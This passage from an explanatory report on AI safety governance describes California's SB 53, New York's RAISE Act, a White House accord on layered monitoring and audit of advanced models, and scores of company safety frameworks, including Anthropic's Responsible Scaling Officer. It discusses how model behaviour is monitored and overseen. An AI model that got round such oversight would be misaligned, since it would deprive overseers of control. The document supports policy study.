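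No official has to approve the framework or the model before release. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Promising an outside review before every launch is riskier for a company than promising to "consider" one, because the company can be fined for missing a review it promised. SB 53 limits this incentive to make weaker promises by listing subjects that every framework must cover, but companies still choose how firmly to commit.

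The law may do more for the people inside the company. It protects safety staff from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, while California has no comparable supervisor. Both laws, like the EU's, built on frameworks that companies had already written, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

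Congress has considered national rules. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act and OpenAI's June proposal to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. In September the White House announced a set of promises instead.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of control over the training and use of their most advanced models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems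 it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also test the controls. An independent board committee will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on them.

On paper, this comes closer to the two proposals than either state law does, because it calls for an internal team with a duty to follow up, an outside evaluator and a board committee. It doesn't specify the internal team leader's rank, and the published accounts don't mention any right for the auditor to publish.

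The accord is also the hardest to enforce. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms similarly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

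The accord has had some effect. ITPro reported that OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to the accord. It might also have some indirect legal force. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled the public about safety, and a signed public promise would give a state a definite standard for judging a company's conduct.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | When it applies | Who checks | After a breach | December 2026 |
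|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models that choose to sign | During development, with a full assessment before release | EU AI Office | Fines or a recall if the company has also broken the AI Act | In force |
| SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Framework at all times, report at release | State attorney general, afterwards | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
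| RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Framework at all times, incident reports within 72 hours | New state office and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Training and use | The company's own auditor and board committee | No legal penalty | Signed, voluntary |

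### How the companies' own frameworks score

The laws leave so much to the companies' frameworks that the contents of those frameworks matter. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against their 65 criteria, using a fixed scale. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for a moderate account with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps. The top scores are 90% and 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

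For an executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75%, Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25%, and the other eight companies scored 0%. Microsoft, for example, has a chief responsible AI officer, but its framework doesn't clearly define the duties. For an advisory committee, OpenAI scored highest, with 90% for its Safety Advisory Group. Meta and Naver scored 25%, and Anthropic scored 10%.

Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. The score was not higher because it was unclear whether the officer decides or advises, as noted in the first section. Anthropic's score for the committee reflects that the company promised only to ask for feedback on conclusions the chief executive and this officer had already reached, and that nobody had a standing duty to advise them.

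OpenAI made nearly the opposite choices, as the study's scores for the two companies show.

| What the framework describes | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% |
| Advisory committee | 10% | 90% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% |
| Board committee for risk | 25% | 90% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% |
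| External audit | 75% | 50% |
| Protection for people who speak up | 90% | 25% |
| All risk governance | 49% | 35% |

A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a company is safer. OpenAI scored 90% for a group that its leaders can overrule or leave out, while Anthropic scored 75% for a person who approves decisions. The scores also depend on judgement, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might place the same passage a step higher or lower. They work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third overall. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

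The larger limitation is that the scores were based on company documents, not conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Anthropic, by contrast, paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and no score for its framework would have predicted this.

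### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, in effect since 8 July. The officer still approves relevant decisions to develop or release models. He also proposes changes to the policy, settles questions about what it means, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, makes sure the work has enough resources and handles reports of violations.

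Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. The policy calls for both the officer and the chief executive to approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may do next. The approval procedure doesn't cover what happens if they disagree, so it is unclear whether the officer has a veto.

The rewrite added some checks on both of them. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because rivals' models are just as dangerous and its own adds little danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report. Since April the trust has been able to demand an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

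Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic said in November that it had crossed that threshold. Its last Risk Report came out in August, so the next is due by about February 2027. If that report is as heavily redacted as METR's November assessment was, the rule should apply for the first time. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, must see a nearly unredacted report, and may publish their criticism without confidential details.

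Staff also have a better way to complain about the officer, because they can now go to a board member. They can report a breach anonymously to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to him. These options matter because one person now approves decisions, interprets the rules and hears complaints about whether the company followed them. The EU Code's preferred arrangement would divide some of that work.

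The standard the officer applies is now looser. Under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It now promises only what it expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do, and presents the rest as recommendations for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company can change the document whenever it likes, so the policy depends on trust. The board has to approve changes, which gives some protection against hasty ones. Still, an officer who can point to a fixed rule is in a stronger position than one who has to win an argument about whether the case for safety is good enough.

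The law may not be able to enforce much of this. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. California would find it harder to seek a penalty if the officer neglected duties that appear only in the policy.

### The case for legal duties

Anthropic's reason for loosening its policy is also a good argument for regulation. The company wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. A legal duty on all developers removes much of that problem, at least where the law applies. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is adequate, possibly under national regulation.

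Companies can also easily withdraw voluntary commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear explanation, and Axon abandoned its promise to consult its ethics board when its chief executive was in a hurry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU Code as a minimum standard, which may come to influence what people expect of developers outside Europe.

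*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures for reducing these risks. Depending on the type of risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, and at least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible. Few companies had tried the measures, so these opinions show expert support but don't establish that the measures work.

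### The case against them

The most serious objection is that companies may meet these requirements only on paper. Making American banks appoint a chief risk officer had no clear effect on their risk, as an earlier section described, and an AI company could likewise give someone the title and change nothing else. METR (2025) offers a free template for a safety framework, with sections on who is responsible for risk and on outside assessors. The template helps small developers, but it would also help a company that wanted only a document that looked complete.

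Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size, but outside evaluation takes up scarce staff and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone has to set up secure access and supervise the evaluators, and the people who know how are often busy. They suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms so that each review doesn't begin with a negotiation. At present, companies often give evaluators little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

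The shortage of qualified evaluators could become the biggest practical problem, depending on how many models the rules cover. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies each released three models a year, and each model needed a separate evaluation for four kinds of risk, that would make 120 evaluations a year. Ten teams could do them if each evaluation took a team one month. But under the AI Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. At 300 models a year, the same assumptions give 1,200 evaluations, which would require 100 teams.

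Far fewer than 100 teams have the right skills and no ties to the companies, so regulators would have to raise the threshold, as the chairs recommend, or let many companies use the exception for those that can't find an evaluator. The AI Office could at least publish how often each company uses the exception, because a company that would rather not have an evaluator has little reason to search hard for one.
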